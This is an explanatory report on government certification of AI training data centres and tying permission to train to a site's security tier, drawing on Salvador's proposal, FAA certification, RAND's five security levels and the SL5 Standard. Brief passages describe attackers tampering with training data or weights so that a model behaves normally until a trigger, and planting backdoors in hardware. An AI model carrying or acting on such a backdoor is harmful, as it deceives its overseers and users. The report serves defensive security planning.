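# Certifying AI training data centres and tying permission to train to their security tier

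## What AI training data centres hold and why governments might certify them

An AI training data centre is a building or campus whose specialised chips train AI models. The largest draw as much electricity as a big city. During training, they hold files that cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and that an intruder could copy. Some proposals would therefore have governments inspect and certify these sites, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft factories. Developers could then train the most sensitive models only at the best protected sites. This is a form of compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

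Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the clearest version of this proposal. A developer planning a very large training run would need a Training Authorization, which is a regulator's permission to start the run at named sites. The regulator would first check each site's security, either for that run alone or through an advance certificate covering models up to a stated "security level". Salvador suggests grading sites by the attackers they can keep out, so a data centre that can stop only moderate efforts would rank below one that can stop a state's cyber forces. A certified site's grade, more generally called its tier, would determine the most sensitive training it may host. Models expected to be more capable would need a higher tier because they are more tempting to steal.

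### Inside a training run

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how servers stand in racks and fast network links join thousands of accelerators into a cluster that works as a single machine. It also describes the systems that keep the cluster running, including power supply, cooling, backup generators and physical security.

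A model starts as a long list of numbers, called weights, with more or less arbitrary values. To train it, the cluster runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Most of this work is pretraining, on a dataset that may include a large part of the useful internet. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower job, such as answering questions helpfully. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model.

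The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The speed of a chip or a site is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Salvador would require a Training Authorization for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which no model had reached when he wrote. Runs that need one are called covered runs. In *Colossus 2* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the Memphis data centre of that name could perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers in August 2026. At full speed, the site would perform 10²⁶ of these operations in under thirteen hours. A real run of that size would probably take several days, because training often uses longer numbers, which slow the chips, and never keeps every chip fully busy.

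Frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models, last weeks or months. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects little benefit from runs longer than about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods to overtake a run that began too early.

Hardware on this scale often fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run suffered 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which draws on 73 days of logs from a cluster of 504 GPUs, treats such failures as a permanent feature of large-scale training. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of the model stored with the other settings the run needs, so that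 engineers can resume from the last save instead of starting again.

Salvador proposes a second use for checkpoints, in which the developer would test them during the run and the regulator would compare the results with the forecast in the application. Checkpoints also add to the work of guarding the site, because each one is a copy of the model at that stage. A copy from the last weeks of a run may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished weights.

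The final training run of a released model is only part of the work done in a training data centre. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and basic research. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs made up about 12 and 23 per cent of this kind of spending. Much of what a rival would want to know comes from the experiments, many of which may be too small to count as covered runs.

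### What an attacker could want

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the valuable assets at such a site. An attacker could try to copy the weights, steal algorithms or data, tamper with the model, or stop the training run.

A model's weights are the obvious target for theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), treats them as the combined result of everything costly that goes into a model, including computing, data and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids paying for both the training and the experiments that preceded it, which by Denain and Wu's figures cost OpenAI several times as much as its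 final training runs.

Someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on its customers, and nobody can take the copy back. RAND points to one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights have already leaked permanently.

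The size of model weights helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the files run to terabytes, so no employee can memorise them and moving them out of a building unnoticed is hard. This is the best technical argument for concentrating on the site. It does not apply where the developer plans to publish the weights, because RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model.

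Algorithms are much harder to protect than model weights, and stealing them helps a thief train future models rather than giving him just one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This knowledge is in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Much of it is never protected by a data centre's security, so certifying the site would protect algorithms less than it protects weights. Training data falls somewhere between the two. Developers often gather it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so there is less to steal, although some of it may be sensitive.

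To tamper with a model, an intruder must be able to change the training data or the weights, not just read them. The altered model might behave normally until some signal triggers different behaviour. Attackers can also act before the training run, and IAPS warns that they may plant backdoors in chips, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. RAND's 2024 study deals only with theft and excludes the integrity of the model, so a site could do well on RAND's scale of security levels without a full assessment of its protection against sabotage.

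A physical attack can stop a training run without any computer skill. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings reports structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. These were cloud facilities, but a training site also depends on transformers, generators and cooling. Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, limit the loss from a short outage if they survive, but the operator would still have to replace wrecked equipment.

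### Why certify the site, and not only the model or the company

Developers already have a commercial reason to protect all this, but the case for government involvement is that this reason is too weak. IAPS argues that a private firm will probably spend too little on preventing a breach because some of the harm falls on national security and on competitors. It judges that AI data centres are not on track to withstand the most capable states. Timing also matters, because some protections are far cheaper to include at the start than to add after the site is finished. IAPS concedes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. A certificate could therefore make theft harder and more expensive, but could not rule it out.

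Site certification is easy to confuse with approval of a design or of an operator. US aviation, which Salvador draws on, treats the three separately. The Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for the factory that makes it, and it also certifies the airline.

Testing a model corresponds roughly to the type certificate. The regulator examines the model's behaviour and decides whether the developer may release it. This testing comes too late to prevent theft during training, when usable checkpoints already exist. Site certification corresponds to the production certificate. Inspectors can examine buildings, networks and staff before any model exists, but they cannot learn from this whether the model will be safe to release. With a company licence, the regulator would judge the developer on factors such as its management,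 competence and record, wherever it trained its models.

Colossus 2 in Memphis shows why a regulator might want more than one kind of approval. SpaceXAI owns the chips there, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users. Even if Anthropic held a licence, the regulator would still need to establish whether the site is secure. Certifying the site would not establish that all three companies are fit to train dangerous models. Salvador combines site approval and model approval in a single process. He allows that an early version might cover only model release, with approval before training added once models become likelier targets of theft.

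### How large the sites are, and whether any country grades them

Sites also appeal to regulators because the important ones are few and hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres through satellite images, permits and other evidence. In late November 2026 it listed these as the five with the most power for computing equipment:

| Site | Power for computing equipment | Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents |
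|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. To put the power figures in context, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The numbers are estimates, and about four in five power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An operator can divide a large site among many jobs and customers, so the whole site may not be used for one training run.

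The 99 sites together have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, and they do not include every AI data centre. Even so, a regulator interested in the largest training runs would have dozens of places to inspect, far fewer than the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of all kinds that Pilz and Heim estimated for 2023. The speed at which sites grow is more likely to be a difficulty than their number. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its power estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 MW within November 2026, so a certificate that described the site at the start of that month might have needed revising by the end.

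No country is known to make permission to train AI at a site depend on the site's security grade, though some governments attach other conditions to AI data centres. The evidence for this is indirect. IAPS found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres, so inspectors have no agreed scale for grading them. New America, a US think tank, found that governments have mostly treated them as ordinary data centres and critical infrastructure, with no separate security requirements. In August 2026, Brookings still treated it as an open question which kinds of AI work should be allowed in which countries, and under what conditions.

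## The proposed process, from site certificate to permission to train

### How US aviation approves designs and factories

Salvador models most of his scheme on the type certificate that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues for aircraft designs, and adds some principles from its production certificate for factories. For a type certificate, the manufacturer submits a design, agrees tests with the FAA and performs them on prototypes, on the ground and in flight. Most requirements come from a standing federal code and can be very precise. *Certified Safe* gives the example of emergency lights, whose power supply must keep them bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380.

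The FAA issues a production certificate when it accepts that a manufacturer can keep building an approved design correctly. The rules, in Subpart G of Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, centre on a quality system. The manufacturer must describe in writing how it will ensure that every product matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The system must control design data so that workers use only the current, correct and approved version. Under the FAA (2013) rule on inspections and tests, officials have access to the quality system, factory, technical data and products, and may watch tests, even at a supplier's premises.

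For a data centre, the counterpart would be a written security system. It would set out who may enter each room, who may copy the weights, how engineers approve software changes and how the operator checks its suppliers. Inspectors could then compare the document with what staff do.

Under the FAA's *Location of or change to manufacturing facilities* rule, a manufacturer needs approval before it moves a factory. For other changes that may affect inspection, conformity to the design or airworthiness, it only has to notify the FAA immediately in writing. AI sites grow quickly, and if a regulator copied this rule, the operator could report a new hall and keep working, but would need approval before moving a training run to another campus. The FAA can also certify a factory abroad if it finds that applying the rules there would place no undue burden on the agency. A rule for AI sites would also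 have to consider the host government. According to the FAA, a production certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it, or until the agency suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date.

The closest legal model for a tiered site certificate is the production limitation record, which comes with the production certificate. Under the FAA's *Production limitation record* (2024), it lists the type certificate number and model of every product the manufacturer may build. A factory approved for one airliner therefore has no general permission to build others. A data centre's certificate could similarly state the highest level of model the site may train.

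Salvador does not mention this record, and the parallel is imperfect. Every aircraft on the list already has an approved design, so the FAA knows exactly what the factory will build. An AI regulator would have to approve a site for models that do not yet exist, with only a forecast of their capabilities. Model theft can also be harder to detect than a manufacturing defect. When a factory's quality system fails, as happened at Boeing, inspectors can look for defects in the aircraft, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so the operator may never learn of the theft.

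### From a compute report to a Training Authorization

Salvador imagines a new agency within the US Department of Energy, the Federal AI Administration, although he thinks the scheme would work equally well under an existing body. He divides a model's life into five phases: ideation, before training, training, compliance testing and post-deployment. The developer needs the regulator's approval to pass the gate between one phase and the next.

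During ideation, the developer discusses its plans informally with the regulator and then reports how much computing it intends to use. A planned run above 10²⁶ FLOP, counting both pretraining and fine-tuning, enters the full process. Salvador took this threshold from the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, and calls it tentative. He chose computing as the filter because developers can estimate it before they start, regulators can verify it, and it correlates strongly with risk. The regulator could also bring in a run slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with a new architecture or unusual projected abilities.

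The regulator would next decide whether the project needs a certification board. Salvador expects most projects above the threshold to need one, except for those that make small changes to existing models. The board would consist of independent machine-learning experts, the senior inspectors and officials on the project, and any consultants it asks for. It would choose how closely to be involved, depending on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the developer wants to release the model. It could then accept or reject the developer's documents at every gate up to final certification.

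Before training, the main document is the Training Authorization Application. The developer must supply five things:

- a full specification of the model, including its architecture, its training data and the way the developer plans to release it, with trade secrets marked
- a training timeline, with the exact number of operations planned and the stages in which the developer will use them
- estimates of the model's capabilities at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range for each and the evidence behind it
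- safety measures for the training period, including frequent tests, which must be in place when training starts and must be able to cope with a model somewhat more capable than expected
- site certification and security, meaning that the data centres which train or store the model must have protection that suits its projected capabilities.

The capability estimates largely determine what kind of site the developer needs, and Salvador expects the regulator to examine them most closely. A developer could support them with results from earlier models and with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. If the regulator cannot confirm that the reasoning is sound, it will probably refuse the application.

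Salvador argues that developers have good reasons to forecast accurately, since they must pay for protection they do not need if they forecast too high and may face a pause or closer scrutiny if they forecast too low. With tiered sites, though, some developers may have more reason to forecast low. A developer with access only to a low-tier site might have to wait years for a better one if it forecast honestly, whereas a low forecast would let it begin training, perhaps without ever being paused. The regulator would therefore have most reason to doubt a forecast just below the limit of the developer's site.

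The board then checks the estimates, the safety measures and the security. Salvador would give it broad powers to inspect and demand information, as the FAA and the US Food and Drug Administration have. If satisfied, the regulator issues the Training Authorization. The authorization sets the model's details, the timeline and the total amount of computing, confirms the safety and security measures, and names the "authorized data centers or compute providers". The developer then notifies the regulator and starts training.

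The words "or compute providers" matter for site security because a cloud company may run many data centres with different levels of protection. An authorization that names only the company would let it choose a less protected one. For the site's grade to count, the regulator would have to name the data centres. It would also need a rule on transfers between them, which Salvador does not give.

### Monitoring the run, and what happens when a forecast is wrong

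During training, the regulator monitors the run and works with the developer on the requirements that the finished model must meet before release. In drug and aircraft approval, this planning is a separate phase. Salvador would do it during training to save time, since training a frontier model takes months anyway.

Monitoring includes routine inspections to confirm that the developer is still using the required security measures. The regulator also checks that the run matches the authorization in scale, data and operations. Most of the monitoring effort goes into comparing the model's abilities at each checkpoint with those forecast.

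Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of hacking problems by the halfway point of training, and the model solves 60 per cent. The developer must then revise its estimates for the rest of the run. Salvador accepts that the developer may be unable to explain the surprise. The developer can restore confidence by correctly predicting results at later checkpoints, or by arguing that the new abilities are no cause for serious concern.

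If the revised estimates are for a significantly more capable model than the developer first forecast, security at the site and around the training run should increase. The board may also pause training if it would probably have refused permission based on the new estimates. Salvador's extreme case is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to improve much further.

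Raising security during a run is harder than this account suggests, because an operator can add guards or withdraw access rights within days but cannot quickly rebuild walls, replace wiring or change how the chips handle the weights. If the site cannot reach the new level, the developer could move the latest checkpoint to a more secure site, if one has enough free chips, but the transfer would create an opportunity for theft.

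A pause stops the model from becoming more capable, but the checkpoint in storage is already more valuable than the regulator assumed when it approved the site. The regulator would still have to decide where that file may be kept. Salvador asks for a margin in the safety measures, and a developer could similarly choose a site one security tier above its forecast. That would make a pause less likely but increase demand for the best protected data centres.

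When training ends, the developer submits the final model with the agreed requirements and test plan, and carries out the tests. The board decides whether to allow release, and its approval may include security requirements for any site that stores the model or runs it for users.

### Two ways to approve a site

Salvador describes two ways of approving a site: for a single run, or in advance up to a security level. He does not compare them, but each has fairly clear advantages.

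Case-by-case approval lets the regulator assess the run and the site together. It would know the model's forecast capabilities, which part of the building the developer will use, who else has equipment there and how staff will reach the weights from outside. It could ask for extra protection where this run needs it and leave out measures that do not apply. It could also begin without an agreed scale of security levels, which is useful while no standard exists for AI data centres. The drawback is that the developer would learn whether its site is good enough only after choosing it, and perhaps after installing thousands of chips, when any serious defect would be expensive to fix. The inspection would also have to finish before the run could start, and a second run at the same site might require much of the same work.

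With pre-certification, most of the inspection happens before anyone applies to train. The operator knows what it must build, can include the costly protections in the original design, and can tell customers which models they may train there. Several developers can rely on the same certification, which would suit a site like Colossus 2, with its three listed users. The regulator can spread its inspections through the year instead of fitting them around launch dates. Salvador lists site certifications among the knowledge a regulator builds up over time, so he evidently expects the regulator to reuse them.

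However, an advance certificate can become out of date as the site grows or attackers improve. It also covers only what the operator controls. If a developer gives hundreds of employees remote access to the weights, a well-guarded building offers limited protection. Pre-certification also requires a scale whose levels mean roughly the same thing at every site, and regulators would have to write that scale first.

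A regulator could combine pre-certification with case-by-case approval, much as the FAA combines its standing code with special conditions for unusual aircraft. The operator would obtain a certificate for the building, power, network and permanent staff. When a developer applied to train there, the regulator would check that the certificate was current, then examine only the arrangements specific to that run. This would keep most of the time saved by pre-certification and still cover the developer's own employees and software. Case-by-case approval alone is probably more practical in the first years, when there would be few covered runs and no settled standard.

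### What the scheme leaves open about sites

*Certified Safe* is a long and detailed plan for approving models, but it devotes only one paragraph to site certification. The pages before the schematic explain the danger of theft and add nothing on how to grade a data centre. Salvador would grade sites by the attackers they can resist, but he does not say how many levels there should be or which capabilities require which level. His grade does not include location or reliability.

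It is also unclear who would hold the certificate. The developer applies for the Training Authorization, but another company often owns the building, and a third may own the chips. In aviation, the manufacturer that holds the production certificate is responsible for its quality system and answers to the FAA through an accountable manager. An AI regulator would need an equally clear rule about which company must fix a security fault and which loses its permission if nobody does.

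Runs that use more than one data centre raise a similar difficulty. The authorization can name several data centres, but Salvador does not say whether all of them must reach the same level. If each site holds a complete copy of the weights, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. It would then be sensible to require the full level at every site and to protect the links between them.

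Salvador would extend similar protection beyond the data centre to every physical or digital location where the developer plans to store or host the model, to the credentials that let employees reach it, and to the code that interacts with it. This makes the scheme much stronger against theft through an office or a stolen password. It also means a site certificate could never be sufficient evidence for a Training Authorization, because some of the risk is outside the site.

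The hardest case is a model that needs more protection than any existing site can provide. Salvador cites RAND's finding that even large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced states. If the regulator applied the rule strictly, it would have to refuse such a run until somebody built a suitable data centre. If it approved the best site available, the top level would reflect what the industry can currently offer rather than what the model requires. The scheme has no exemption or procedure for this situation, although for the most capable models this choice could matter more than any detail of the application form.

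### Separate licences for training and for computing

In Salvador's proposal, the site is one part of an application to train a particular model. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would license training and facilities separately. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), it proposes a training licence for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Salvador's threshold, and a compute licence for facilities above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

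The compute threshold is very low for a rule about frontier training. About a hundred H100 chips computing with 16-bit numbers reach it, whereas Colossus 2 has the capacity of well over a million H100s. A facility at the threshold would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to perform the 10²⁵ operations that trigger the training licence. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model alone in any useful time.

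That wide reach has some value because developers could split a run between smaller facilities, and many important experiments need far less than a frontier cluster. A separate licence also gives the regulator a direct relationship with the operator, even when no covered run is under way. But a capacity threshold does not measure how well a site is protected. To create the link Salvador wants, a regulator would have to add security grades to the compute licence and make the training licence valid only at sites with the right grade.

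Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal for domestic regulation follows the phases of development, with risk assessments and approval before training, reports on how data centres are used, and a further gate before release. The usage reports would give the regulator evidence of what a data centre has been doing, whereas a site certificate records only which models it may train. If the regulator received the reports during a run, it could compare them with the Training Authorization and investigate any large undeclared job.

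### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Dario Amodei has since made the comparison with aviation too. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which such rules would cover. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that US rules for AI should follow the example of agencies like the FAA. He wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block or reverse the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. He also asks for strong security standards to protect model weights, and for companies to work with the government against major attackers.

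Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to run a security programme for the whole development environment, including weights, training infrastructure, partners' access and internal processes. The programme would have to withstand threats from both outsiders and insiders and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would describe it publicly in general terms and give a government agency detailed documents on request.

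Developers would also have to hire or organise people to attack their defences regularly, and report the kinds of weakness found and the progress of repairs. As the field matures, Anthropic would support trials in which government agencies run these tests or take part in them. This is the closest the framework comes to a site inspection. The framework has no data centre certificates, tiers or permission to train. The phrase about consequences implies that more dangerous models need better protection, as in Salvador's scheme, but the framework sets no fixed levels that an official could use to check a developer's judgement.

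The enforcement powers also concentrate on release. Anthropic lists four grounds on which an agency might act:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed.

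The remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further covered models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. None would stop a training run at a badly protected site. There would be separate civil penalties for missing evaluations, safety frameworks and incident reports, and for false statements, but the framework specifies no penalty for weak security.

This would burden developers, including Anthropic, much less than Salvador's scheme. They could start training without waiting for an inspection and move a run between data centres without asking anyone. The duty would also cover the model in offices and at partner companies, which a building's certificate would not. But the agency might first learn of a serious failure after a theft. The developer would have 15 days from discovering it to file a report, and by then the thief could have made any number of copies. Amodei accepts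 that more aggressive rules may become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

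## Security levels and the controls each one requires

RAND's 2024 study of model weights has the kind of scale that Salvador's scheme lacks, with five security levels called SL1 to SL5.

### RAND's five levels

RAND first sorted hacking and spying operations into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. The researchers then listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. With help from experts, they scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. They generally placed a defence against a method in the lowest security level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for that method. They then adjusted the lists of defences over several rounds of consultation with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

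Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs and untargeted attacks. Its operator requires a second proof of identity at login, records who opens sensitive files and encrypts the weights as well as it reasonably can. SL2 is meant to stop professionals who make a moderate effort or do not single out the developer. At this level, the operator keeps the weights only on servers, never on employees' own machines, guards admit only authorised people to the data centre, and outside specialists review the defences. RAND does not count dishonest employees among the attackers SL2 is meant to stop, although it considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

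SL3 is meant to stop criminal hacking syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND groups insiders with outsiders because defending robustly against either requires a similar investment, even though some of the measures differ. Employees can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and staff regularly search the premises for unauthorised devices. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so that one failure does not expose them.

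At SL4 the attackers are the world's leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, running the kind of operation they can carry out more than 100 times a year. RAND no longer relies on software alone at the critical points, so hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. The processors use confidential computing, which protects data during use inside a sealed-off part of the chip. Nobody may bring devices near the equipment, and the number of independent security layers rises to four. RAND warns that moving critical protections into hardware may change how operators set up data centres.

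SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Unless the model is in production use, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised, critical hardware and software come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier, and there are eight independent layers of security. RAND describes systems at the lower levels as likely to stop their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these top-priority operations.

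A hardened site, meaning a data centre built to resist theft and sabotage by capable states, would be at roughly SL4 or SL5. The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. Eight of RAND's 38 kinds of theft are probably feasible only for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, and RAND thinks many companies may not have considered them.

### Why grade by attacker, and why the grade is hard to test

Defining security levels by the attackers they must resist suits a tier system because a regulator can apply the same scale to models and sites. The regulator can decide which attackers a model must be protected from, then look for a site that can resist them. The definition of each level can also stay the same as defensive technology changes.

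RAND also favours fixed levels because organisations that set their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security. General frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, have moved towards letting each organisation set its own. That is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but the differences matter more when a theft would also harm the public. Several developers' safety policies tie security to a model's risk, often by naming the attackers that the security must withstand, and RAND designed its levels to fit these policies.

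Testing is much harder because an inspector cannot commission a top-priority attack by a foreign state, and a hired team's failure to break in does not show that a better team would fail. The historical record is little help, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

The definitions also don't specify a probability for "likely". A site with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts would have only about a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten. A regulator would have to decide whether a level covers protection from one attempt or from several years of them.

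A site's security level is that of its least protected route to the weights, so the regulator could not average the site's scores. RAND stresses that extra protection against one kind of theft does not make up for weakness against another, since a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can make the system's other protections irrelevant.

The experts largely agreed about which controls belong in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people can safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. This disagreement is a serious weakness because regulators most need a reliable scale at the top levels.

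A site's security level can also fall without any change at the site. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If criminal groups acquired abilities that only states had in 2024, the controls RAND lists for SL3 might no longer stop them. A certificate would therefore need to name the edition of the controls it was based on, and the regulator would need to revise the controls often.

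In practice, inspectors would check for controls and infer the level from them. RAND did not write its lists for this purpose and describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its 2026 study of algorithms extends the five levels from weights to research knowledge, and RAND calls that framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. Someone still has to turn the levels into pass-or-fail requirements for operators.

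### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to specify controls for the highest security level. They published version 0.1 in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the text. The web edition, updated on 4 June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, written as an overlay, or set of additions, to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a site that met all 43 would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

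The Standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for developers close to automating their own AI research. Such a developer would gain much of a model's value by using it internally, so strict isolation is more practical than it would be for a model with millions of customers.

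The Standard also covers more than RAND's levels do. RAND considered only the theft of weights, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want to keep both models and research secret, prevent tampering and keep the systems available. The operators of two sites could both claim SL5 but mean different things by it, so a certificate would have to state which definition applies.

The controls fall into five streams. In the network stream, the developer trains and studies its models on an SL5 Network with no outside connections. This network may join several buildings, but each link between them needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Machines with direct access to the weights of the most sensitive models are kept in closed-off sections called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code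 may run. Researchers can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network, where machines have no direct access to those weights.

Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, which makes the weights slow to copy out because they are so large. If a model fills two terabytes and the cap is one megabit per second, copying it would take about 185 days, even if nobody noticed the attempt. On an ordinary data centre link of ten gigabits per second, it would take under half an hour. The cap still allows about 20,000 words of plain text per second, which is enough for people to read the model's answers.

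The Standard sets no limit, so these figures are only an illustration. A laboratory full of AI researchers could find such a cap restrictive, since a thousand AI agents producing 40 words a second each would exceed it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only summaries. They acknowledge that the method works only while the model is much larger than the output its users need. RAND's experts had already disagreed about such limits. Some found them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

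Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most closely held secrets, for the physical stream. All equipment on the SL5 Network is kept in a Red Zone, an enclosure with gap-free walls, floor and ceiling. It has no windows unless safety rules require them, and its entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, because faint emissions from electronic equipment can reveal what it is processing. The racks that process the most sensitive models have additional shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold in power.

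The machine stream requires an accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over its host, the server that controls it. The accelerator keeps its own cryptographic keys, decrypts data only inside itself and blocks the host from the memory that holds the weights. It encrypts what it sends to other accelerators, and it can prove to a remote machine that it is genuine and running approved firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. It must also resist physical tampering and may erase its secrets if it detects any.

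Current chips do not do all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and the accelerator does not control it. Commercial chipmakers also do not design against physical attacks.

To limit the danger from employees, the Standard gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, which are separate from the site's security level. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two highest levels, the developer also interviews the employee and people who know them. Screening recurs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the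 weights.

The supply chain stream begins with an inventory of suppliers and security terms that also bind their subcontractors. Developers inspect critical hardware for counterfeits and tampering, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. Thiergart and colleagues extend these checks to data, because text or code from outside may contain material meant to corrupt a model. Developers hold this data in a physically separate area until automated screening has cleared it, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening does not work against sophisticated attackers, so for now much of the benefit comes from the separation.

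### Requirements to settle before construction, and open questions

An operator cannot easily put a continuous shielded enclosure around a hall already full of equipment. The Red Zone's shielding, power filtering, entrances, and pipe and cable openings therefore belong in the architect's first drawings, as do the protected conduits that carry enclave traffic between buildings.

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility and may have no direct network connection to another enclave. Transfers above the cap must be carried on encrypted storage devices. A developer training an SL5 model would therefore probably need to fit the whole run into one facility, which affects the choice of land and power supply long before any chips are installed.

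Accelerators need even earlier decisions, because nobody can add their security features once the chipmaker has sent the design for manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chipmakers while the architecture can still change, several years before delivery. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That is realistic only if suitable buildings and chips are already in place. A regulator planning an SL5 tier would have to publish its construction rules years before it expected the first model to need them.

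Thiergart and colleagues highlight three unsolved problems. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without access to government information or new legal powers. They are unsure whether anyone will find a reliable way to detect hostile material in training data. They also doubt whether even several encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against a state. If they cannot, training across distant sites might be impossible at SL5 or need very different methods. One speculative idea is for couriers to carry updates between sites every day.

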